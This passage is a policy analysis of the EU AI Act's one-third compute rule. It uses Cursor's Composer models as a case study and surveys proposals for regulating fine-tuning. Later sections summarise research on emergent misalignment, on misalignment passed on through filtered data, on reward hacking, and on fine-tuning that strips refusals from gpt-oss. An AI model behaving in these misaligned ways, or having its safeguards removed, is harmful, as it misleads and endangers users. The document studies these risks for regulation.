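Cursor would have to be badly wrong about the split to fall below the threshold. A modification reaches a third of the original compute when it makes up a quarter of the total, and Cursor put its own share of Composer 2 at three quarters. The Commission's narrower definition of compute for lower-tier models, which excludes generating attempts in reinforcement learning, would not change the result either. If all of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning and it trained once on every token the model generated, generation would account for a quarter of the operations. Excluding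 it lowers the ratio of Cursor's compute to the original from 3 to 2.25, which is still almost seven times the threshold.

Cursor is therefore very probably the provider of both models, if they are general-purpose models and Cursor has placed them on the EU market. This and the other legal conclusions below are inferences from the guidelines, not rulings.

### Estimating the total

The percentages don't show whether the Composer models exceed 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Determining that requires an absolute figure for Kimi K2.5's training compute, which can be estimated from Moonshot's reports.

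Moonshot trained the model in two large steps. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, give 15.5 trillion tokens for the pre-training of the earlier model, which also has 32 billion active parameters. With the formula from the background section, this comes to:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The training described so far accounts for only half of the compute used to train Composer's base model. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot continued training from a checkpoint near the end of that run on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, which added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Two further stages, which taught the model to handle longer inputs, used another 0.7 trillion tokens and added about 0.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the base model's total to roughly 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot also trained a separate component for processing images,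 but this took very little compute by comparison.

Combining this figure with Cursor's percentages gives the following estimates, in FLOP:

| Model | Base's share | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

Both totals are well above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Cursor's training exceeds it in each case even without the compute inherited from Moonshot. If Cursor had counted only the original Kimi K2 as its base, the same percentages would give totals of 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25, which are also above the threshold.

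The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that Cursor measured its split in FLOP. By the formula, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model of this size on about 94 trillion tokens, which is three times as many as Moonshot used for both of its steps and a lot for a specialised model. Cursor may have compared chip-hours or money instead. Chips perform far fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training on it, so a share measured in chip-hours would overstate the FLOP of a company that does a lot of reinforcement learning. However, Cursor did much of its training in low-precision arithmetic, which allows more operations per hour.

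The Commission's method also probably differs from the one Cursor used for its marketing chart. For example, Cursor used earlier versions of Composer to set up training environments for later ones, and it is unclear whether that work belongs in the cumulative count.

A model built on Kimi K2.5 reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP of additional training. Cursor's estimated contribution is 4.5 times that amount for Composer 2 and 8.5 times for Composer 2.5. Composer 2 would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if its estimate were more than 4.5 times too high, which is possible if Cursor measured chip-hours, but unlikely. Composer 2.5 is almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP. For both models, the evidence that Cursor passed the one-third threshold is stronger than the evidence that it passed 10^25 FLOP.

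### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

Cursor could argue that the Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to Composer because it only writes software. The technical report gives this argument some support by describing Composer 2 as "specializing entirely on coding ability" and contrasting such models with "general-purpose alternatives".

The Commission's indicative criterion suggests that Cursor's models are general-purpose, because they were trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP and generate text, which includes code. The Commission excludes models with only a narrow set of abilities, but its examples are much narrower than programming. They include models that increase image resolution, fill in damaged parts of pictures, play chess or forecast the weather. In each example, the developer trained the model specifically for that purpose, whereas Cursor started with a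 general-purpose model and trained it further.

Software engineering also covers many different activities. Composer 2 reads vague complaints in ordinary English, searches logs, plans changes, answers questions and monitors long-running jobs. Cursor offers a development kit for customers to build their own agents on Composer 2.5. This fits another part of the Act's definition, that others can integrate the model into a variety of systems or applications.

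Tests outside programming would be better evidence of whether Composer is general-purpose than the product description. Kimi K2.5 scored 87.1% on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, and can process images and video. If Composer kept most of this ability, it can still perform a wide range of tasks, even if Cursor sells it for only one profession. Cursor would have a serious argument that Composer isn't general-purpose if the additional training erased most of that ability. The benchmarks on which Cursor compares Composer with other models all measure programming, so they can't show whether this happened. Composer is probably general-purpose, since a model rarely loses most of its abilities when further training consists largely of code and English instructions.

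### A model offered only inside its maker's product

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for anyone to download, but Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own desktop, web, mobile and command-line products. A company in this position might argue that it sells an AI system and does not put the model inside it on the market.

This argument is weak under the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies regardless of how the developer places the model on the market. Recital 97 adds that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available, the model should also count as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise lists "integration into applications" among the ways of placing a model on the market. Composer also has its own name and price per token, and customers can select it separately from the other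 models in the tool. If customers in the EU can use the product, Cursor has very probably placed the model on the EU market.

Fireworks AI's involvement does not make it the provider. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that generated attempts during reinforcement learning, but Cursor's training software calculated the new parameters and sent them to Fireworks after each step. Cursor also designed the training and released the result under its own name. Even if Fireworks had done more of the work, Cursor would still fit the Act's definition of a provider, which covers a company that has a model developed for it.

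### An original below the systemic-risk threshold and a total above it

Kimi K2.5 appears to belong in the lower tier by compute, with pre-training at about 60% of the threshold. It is less clear how much compute Moonshot used afterwards. It generated fine-tuning examples with several of its own models, including some it has not released, and then used reinforcement learning, for which it has not published a compute figure. In one method, the model learned to delegate work to frozen copies of earlier versions. Although the copies' parameters were not updated, generating their output would still count toward cumulative compute. These steps would have to add about two thirds as much compute as all the pre-training to take Kimi K2.5 past 10^25 FLOP.

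If the original model's training compute was already above 10^25 FLOP, Cursor modified a model that already had systemic risk, and the guidelines clearly give it the full safety duties. If not, Cursor started with a lower-tier model and ended with one above the threshold, a case the guidelines' section on modifiers does not discuss. The same case arises whenever the original is below the threshold and a modification using more than a third of the original's compute brings the total above it. When the modification uses three times the original's compute, as with Composer 2, the total exceeds the threshold if the original used more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

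A company in Cursor's position can reasonably argue that it owes only documentation. The guidelines describe a modifier's safety duties only for original models that already have systemic risk. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise says that the modifier's duties cover only the modification unless the original is a systemic-risk model. The AI Office's draft had expressly covered originals below the threshold, but the Commission dropped that condition, and a company could argue that it was entitled to rely on the change.

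The opposite argument is stronger because it rests on the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, with no exception for a model built on another developer's model. Once Cursor is the provider of Composer, that article applies to it as to any other provider. The annex to the guidelines supports this reading because it counts the compute used to train inherited weights toward a model's total. The condition that the Commission dropped would mainly have affected modifiers who did not otherwise count as providers. Cursor already counts as a provider under the one-third rule, so the Act applies to it without that condition.

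The scale of Cursor's own compute makes the documentation-only reading even harder to defend. If the estimates are right, Cursor used more than 10^25 FLOP on each model, not counting the base model's training. That would be enough to trigger the full safety duties if Cursor had trained the model from scratch. It would be odd for Cursor to escape those duties because it started with a model that was already capable.

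Cursor could still contest the classification by showing that Composer lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weak results outside programming would support this argument, but in its publicity Cursor describes Composer 2 as a "frontier-level coding model" and presents benchmark scores close to those of models from the leading laboratories at the time.

### Documentation or risk assessment

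The answer determines whether anyone has to examine how Cursor's training changed the model's risks. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3 on CyberGym, a test in which a model receives a general description of a known weakness in real software and has to find it, somewhat below the 50.6 that Moonshot listed for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Cursor then used several times the original compute to make the model better at understanding and changing software. This could well have also improved its ability to find and exploit such weaknesses, and Moonshot's results for the original model would not show by how much.

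In the lower tier, Cursor would need only documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. It would not have to test the model for dangerous abilities. The deeplearning.ai newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pre-training and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. The training summary would have to describe at least the main sources of that data.

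In the upper tier, Cursor would owe the full safety duties, and some of its existing practices would help it meet them. It routes all internet traffic from its training environments through a service that enforces access rules, and it used monitoring agents to find the reward hacking in Composer 2.5. Cursor did both for engineering reasons, and neither amounts to an assessment of systemic risk.

The assessment would also have to keep up with frequent changes. Cursor uses real users' reactions to train Composer and has described releasing improved checkpoints several times a day. Few of these updates will affect the model's risks much on their own, but a provider in the upper tier would need some way to notice when their combined effect had become significant.

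### The new owner and the next model

Cursor, once a small company building on a larger one's work, is now part of SpaceX. It announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, in April 2026, and in June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock (Fortune, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August, according to tbreak, a technology news site. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* quotes Cursor as expecting access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build by the end of November.

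The new name does not change who trained the Composer models or what they contain. Composer 2.5 still appears on the product page under the Grok Build banner, with Kimi K2.5 as its base. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the product also still supports models from other developers, including Anthropic, Google and several makers of open-weight models. The company is normally only the provider of the system for those models. It may therefore have all the duties of a model provider for some models in the product and none for others.

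When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 40 times the systemic-risk threshold. The one-third rule isn't needed to identify the provider of a model trained from scratch. It matters more for companies that, like Cursor in March 2026, can afford to train on this scale but still start with someone else's weights. A company that fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 on a few thousand examples will use far less than a third of the original compute, even if its changes make the model more dangerous.

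## Small modifications that change a model's risk

The one-third rule uses the compute used for a modification as a rough measure of how much it changes the model's risk. That is reasonable for a company like Cursor, which appears to have used several times the compute of the original training. Most modifiers use a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and for them the rule works only if small modifications leave the risk roughly unchanged.

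*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a modification can raise risk by adding capabilities or by weakening the original developer's safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Either can happen deliberately or by accident. For example, a security firm that trains a model to find weaknesses in its clients' software also makes the model more useful to attackers. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets made models less safe. People can also remove safeguards deliberately and cheaply.

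Most of this evidence comes from experiments. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused it.

### Compute as a guide to capability

Compute works best as a measure of general ability. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting unseen text, called the test loss, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use this relationship to calculate how much extra training makes a detectable difference. In their formula, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Because the loss varies by about 1% anyway, they look for a fall of 2%:

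(new compute / original compute)^(−0.15) = 0.98

new compute / original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An increase of 14.4% in training compute is therefore the smallest that reliably produces a detectable improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos round it to 15% and propose that regulators count fine-tuning towards a compute threshold only when it uses more than that share of the original training compute, in one run or several. They wrote this for a US executive order that the government has since revoked, but the calculation also applies to the European rule. The European Commission sets its threshold at a third of the original compute. By the same formula, that much extra compute lowers the loss by about 4%, so the threshold is roughly twice as high as it needs to be to detect a general improvement.

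The formula describes more training of the same general kind, but a modifier who wants one particular skill can gain much more than it predicts. Williams and colleagues report a 2023 study in which Davidson and colleagues examined techniques for improving a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

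Pistillo and Villalobos accept that cost figure but argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve greatly at one task while its average performance barely changes. But the abilities that are dangerous from a regulator's perspective may be specific ones, such as finding flaws in software.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe ways to gain ability that a compute threshold largely misses:

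- Distillation and related ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. They suggest that regulators allow for this saving. If a regulator applied the full factor to a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it would treat the model as having used 2 × 10^25, which is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.
- Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, saves between 20% and 76%.
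- A developer can let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

They caution that these estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. A precise correction factor in law would be premature, but training compute clearly understates the ability of a model that uses any of these techniques.

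### Emergent misalignment

Compute is a much poorer guide to how a model behaves. The best-known evidence is *Emergent misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then looked for changes in unrelated behaviour.

The training data consisted of 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with code containing security flaws. The requests did not ask for insecure code, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). When the researchers then asked the fine-tuned models ordinary questions, some of the answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or gave malicious advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

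A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how far it accords with human values) and for coherence. Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often such a model misbehaves in general, but even that rate is far too high for a product with many users.

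The experiment matters for the one-third rule because of its controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. When the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Training on either version of the flawed-code dataset takes about the same compute, so a test based on compute would treat the two modifications alike, although one made the model behave badly on unrelated subjects and the other mostly did not.

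### The share of the original compute

A rough upper estimate shows how far this fine-tuning was below the threshold. If each of the 6,000 examples contained 1,000 tokens, which is generous for a short request and a piece of code, the whole set would come to 6 million tokens. For an original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the share is:

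(6 × 10^6) / (15 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^−7, or 0.00004%

The one-third threshold for that model is 5 trillion tokens, more than 800,000 times as many. Even if the model had originally been trained on only a trillion tokens, the share would be 0.0006%, and the modifier would still need about 55,000 times as much data to reach a third.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. One pass over 6 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Even the AI Office's abandoned draft threshold of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP was nearly 3,000 times higher. A threshold low enough to cover this experiment would cover almost every company that fine-tunes a large model.

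### Later experiments

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times since, but they disagree about its causes and how robust it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a "persona" already latent in the model, the model may respond to the intent that the data implies, or the training process itself may make the misalignment broad. The third explanation is consistent with 2026 work, cited in *Follow the Gradient*, which found that a generally misaligned solution is more stable and fits the data better than one limited to the narrow task.

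Nadaf tested the persona explanation on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one across four unrelated topics. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was meant to learn, so companies could not yet use this method.

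Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on this smaller model, and the educational framing did not prevent misalignment. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A company should therefore not assume that a harmless framing makes flawed data safe.

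Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against the next round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. This casts doubt on using a small number of safe examples to fix a misaligned model.

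In the same experiment, Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of the misalignment. The model was giving harmful answers to harmless questions, but its answers to harmful questions had changed little. A modifier who checks only that the model still refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss the misalignment.

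Some evidence suggests that modifiers could predict which questions will draw harmful answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representations. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If this result holds more widely, a company could use this measure to choose its test questions before training begins. Li and colleagues also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another, which is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's shared pattern. Nadaf studied only one original model, which may explain part of the difference.

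Inspecting the data is not enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to the remaining sequences, but training another model on them could still make it misaligned.

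These experiments show that a very small modification can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. The European Commission argues that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of a large modification, and that argument therefore also applies to some very small ones. The experiments do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong, and most companies do not train on thousands of flawed examples.

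### A compute threshold combined with a risk scan

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), Hacker and Holweg reject a test based on compute alone, partly because of emergent misalignment. They also consider the opposite approach, which would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until thorough testing showed otherwise. They find that this fits the AI Act's focus on risk but would overburden companies that cannot run such tests. They propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of how a change could affect everyone with a stake in it.

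The test works as follows:

1. The company compares the compute of its modification with that of the original training. If it has used more than a third, it becomes a provider unless it produces extensive evidence that the change is not substantial.
2. Whatever the compute, the company scans for risks that the modification introduces or increases. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easily someone would detect them.
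3. If the scan reveals a major risk, the company becomes a provider even if it is far below the compute threshold. An increase in general risk brings the documentation duties of Articles 53 and 54, and an increase in systemic risk also brings the safety duties of Article 55.

Hacker and Holweg took the compute level from the AI Office's draft, which they read as setting it at a third of the original model's compute, the same as in the final rule. They concede that a third may seem too high, but think it justifiable if it is always combined with a scan. To trace a fault's source, they recommend running the same tests on the original and the modified model and analysing the differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* supports this approach, warning that a score for the fine-tuned model alone mixes the original's faults with those caused by fine-tuning.

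Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on a small dataset of news reports about an organisation. Several reports mention accusations of misconduct there, and the fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. The fine-tuning uses well below a third of the original model's training compute, but the scan would have shown that the data named real people and that the model might invent claims about them. Hacker and Holweg therefore classify the modification as substantial, at least for general risk, and the company as a provider. They leave open whether invented accusations could amount to a systemic risk. Fine-tuning on ordinary data about industrial machinery would usually pass the same scan.

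Even under this classification, Articles 53 and 54 of the present Act would not require the company to correct the model's tendency to accuse people falsely. Hacker and Holweg propose a future reform with two tracks, which would add duties between paperwork and the full set of obligations. Companies that modify a model substantially would have to evaluate the risk before release, in proportion to the change. Those making minor modifications would only have to scan for consequences, document the result and meet their ordinary duties of care.

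A small firm that mainly customises existing models could limit itself to consequence scanning, following an established code of conduct and filling in documentation templates. Its liability for harm would stay the same. These requirements would be much closer to a safety floor than the present rules are, because even the smallest firm would have to think about risk before releasing a model.

The scan is weakest in the cases that motivated it. A company that knew its training data contained insecure code would probably expect the model to write insecure code, but not to praise dictators. If the company did not know about the flaws, or had trained on the filtered numbers, a review of the data would reveal nothing. Only tests of the finished model could reveal the problem, and Hacker and Holweg hesitate to require them of everyone.

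Their definition of a substantial change is also open to dispute. It covers any modification that substantially increases a relevant risk, except when the model gets worse on only one risk but improves on several others, and those improvements matter most for its purpose. A company could use this exception to play down a serious new danger.

### Duties for a narrow class of modifiers

Williams and colleagues would start from the most worrying modifications and leave everyone else alone. In their sketch, a modifier could have duties only if the law already regulated the original model. It would then have to meet one of two further conditions:

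- It has significantly altered the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly.
- It has other reasons to believe that the modification could have made the risk unacceptable. Regulators could name warning signs, such as an explicit warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute.

A modifier in this class would have to register with the authority and report which model it had changed, how, and what it planned to do with the result. It would also have to show either that the modification did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against the risk, such as adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. The modifier could rely on the original developer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a given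 use, and show that the argument still holds. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption for models that the original developer has shown to be harmless even without safeguards.

One comparison is with aviation, where a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate covering both the part and its effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter rules, and an extensive redesign may need a completely new certificate.

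Compute has a smaller role here than in the one-third rule. Williams and colleagues suggest, for example, a warning level at 10% of the threshold that brings an original model under regulation. For the AI Act's upper tier, that would be 10^24 FLOP. The one-third threshold for an original model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is about 17 times higher.

The table applies the tests to three modifications of such a model and shows whether the modifier would have duties.

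| Modification | One-third rule alone | Hacker and Holweg | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples with unnoticed flaws | No | Only if the scan reveals a major risk | Only if the company had reason to suspect a problem |
| Knowingly weakening safeguards with little compute | No | Yes, if the risk rises significantly | Yes, if the change is significant |
| Further general training with 10^25 FLOP, 20% of the original | No | Only if the scan reveals a major risk | Probably, because of the compute |

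Both proposals deal well with deliberate changes, which the one-third rule misses, but neither reliably covers accidental ones. The "know or have reason to believe" condition protects honest small firms, but it also gives careless ones an incentive not to test their models.

### The case for counting compute

The one-third rule has practical advantages over these proposals. A company can calculate its compute from the number of tokens before training starts, and an authority can later check the figure against records. A company can test a model's capabilities or behaviour only after modifying it, and the result depends on the method. The same experiment produced a misalignment rate of 20% or 6%, depending on the questions.

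Other easily checked criteria are no better. Williams and colleagues consider a company's size, which is simple to verify but a weak indicator of risk. The type of training data is more informative, but dangerous biological data is hard to distinguish from ordinary biological data.

The number of modifiers is another difficulty. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. If each of those Llama versions needed a week of an evaluator's time, the work would take 1,500 evaluators about a year. Williams and colleagues fear that spreading the few such experts over many more companies would lower the quality of safety work.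 Some firms might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check.

A small firm may also be unable to carry out the assessment that a risk test requires. If it fine-tunes a model through an API, it cannot inspect the weights and may not know which safeguards the original developer used or how they work. Evaluating whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge that a company building a customer-service assistant does not have.

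These are good arguments against giving every modifier the duties of Article 55, but they do not justify exempting modifiers from every duty. Rao and colleagues checked for misalignment by asking eight harmless questions 50 times each and having a small, inexpensive model score the answers. Most companies that can fine-tune a model could run this 400-prompt test before and after modifying it. The test would probably reveal a change as large as the one Betley and colleagues found. It would miss rarer faults and would not measure dangerous abilities, so it could only be a minimum requirement, with specialist evaluations added for the narrower class that Williams and colleagues describe.

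Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for modifiers and rules for original developers, and regulating modifiers directly only if modified models still cause enough harm. The guidance would advise modifiers to choose models with proper documentation, assess any modification they suspect of raising risk, and release the result only if they can reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Waiting for evidence of harm limits costs, but it relies on regulators being able to trace harm to a modification. Williams and colleagues found that difficult, and it will remain so while modifiers below the threshold have no duty to register or report incidents.

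## Making the original developer answer for later modifications

Williams and colleagues would regulate original developers before modifiers, and the one-third rule already implies a similar division of responsibility. The European Commission argues that the original provider cannot foresee how modifications above the threshold will change systemic risk. If so, the provider can presumably foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should cover them in its own risk assessment.

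The Commission does not draw this conclusion itself, and one part of the guidelines counts against it. The original provider's lifecycle duties do not extend to versions that independent outsiders make. An outsider who fine-tunes the model with 5% of the original compute is not normally a provider either.

The most plausible reading is that the original provider must assess how dangerous its model could become when others modify it, but need not test each modified version. That is still a lot to foresee. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it includes modifications that use up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $23 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. The arrangement also depends on the original model being in the upper tier, because the provider of a lower-tier model may have no risk assessment to cover later modifications.

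### Modifications in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly supports this division of labour. It covers in some detail people who modify a model in order to misuse it. Safeguards must suit the way the provider releases the model and be "sufficiently robust" against attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. When providers test for dangerous capabilities, they must draw out at least as much from the model as likely misusers could, and the chapter suggests fine-tuning as one method. A provider that publishes its weights should therefore assume that attackers will retrain them, and should test the model by retraining it first. Providers must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability and for the possibility that someone disables the safeguards.

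The chapter has much less on companies that modify a model for legitimate reasons. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with modifiers and must tell them about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. Signatories must also monitor the model after release, for example by watching software repositories. If they have reason to believe that their safety justification no longer holds, perhaps because further training has changed the model's capabilities, they must update their report to the AI Office.

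No measure expressly requires a provider to predict the accidental effects of other companies' fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, and the chapter lists misalignment with human intent as a source of risk, so there is a good argument for including such effects. But a provider could plausibly conclude that testing against attackers is enough.

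The Code allows providers to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk if they find the risk acceptable. One suggested safeguard is staged access, in which the provider initially withholds the weights. The duty to protect a model's weights against theft applies only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download", and never applies to a model less capable than one with public weights. A provider that finds the risk unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but after publication it can remove only the copies it controls.

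The chapter also reduces some duties for models that resemble ones already assessed. A provider may treat its model as a "similarly safe or safer model" for a particular risk by comparing it with a reference model, under these conditions:

- The reference model's provider has completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and reported to the AI Office, or the model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.
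- The provider of the new model knows enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models that would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that it has risen.

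The provider then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. This could help a modifier that has passed the one-third threshold and taken on the safety duties, for instance after adapting a model to another language. It would probably not help a company like Cursor, which trained Composer 2 to score well above Kimi K2.5 on coding tests, since coding ability is relevant to the risk of cyberattacks. The conditions also do little to catch accidental changes in behaviour. A misaligned model could score the same as the original on tests of ability, and its maker might not know that anything was wrong.

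The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission lists OpenAI and Mistral AI among the Code's signatories, and both have published open-weight models. Regulators can supervise a dozen such companies far more easily than tens of thousands of modifiers.

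### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss language models in August 2025, its researchers investigated how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that developers of other open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are weak evidence of how a model behaves after someone retrains it.

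The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing who could not build a comparable model from scratch. At the prices assumed above, even $10 million would buy only about 14% of the compute used to train a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model. For a model of that size, the one-third rule would therefore leave this kind of modification to the original provider's assessment.

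The team removed the model's tendency to refuse and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The team did not study self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because it considered the model far from a worrying level. It compared the modified model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level. A model at that level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

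The modified gpt-oss still performed worse than o3 overall. Its biology results improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, and it slightly outperformed the other open-weight models on some tests. The fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity because most of the model's failures came from weak general skills, such as managing its time. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

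The study may have overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their limited data and fairly simple tools may have caused them to miss some of gpt-oss's abilities. Most of their tests also used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones.

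They also warn against judging a release only by the risk it adds to what is already available. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming like a large step. The Code's main test reduces this problem by requiring providers to define measurable risk tiers, usually based on capabilities. However, the Code's exemption from security duties depends on a comparison with models that are already public.

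Outside experts reviewed the study's methods but did not repeat the work, because OpenAI says the fine-tuning required too many resources. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had restricted the review to catastrophic risks and to changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI reports that the outside feedback changed its final process. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, favours audits in which outsiders have full access to an open-weight model, because tests of its inputs and outputs cannot show how modification would change its risks.

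The study's main limitation for the one-third rule is that it concerned deliberate misuse. A company that unknowingly trains gpt-oss on flawed data could still create a model that behaves badly in ways the researchers did not test. The results also depend on the fine-tuning methods of 2025. The Code requires signatories to revisit an assessment when better testing methods cast serious doubt on it, but a developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

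### Open-weight releases in 2026

Developers have not agreed on a common procedure for such tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, found large differences in safety practices between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standards.

Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, explains its approach to releasing models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company considers both whether a model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it. It tests its models before release, supports people who defend against misuse, and favours staged releases because it cannot reverse a full one. At each stage, it aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

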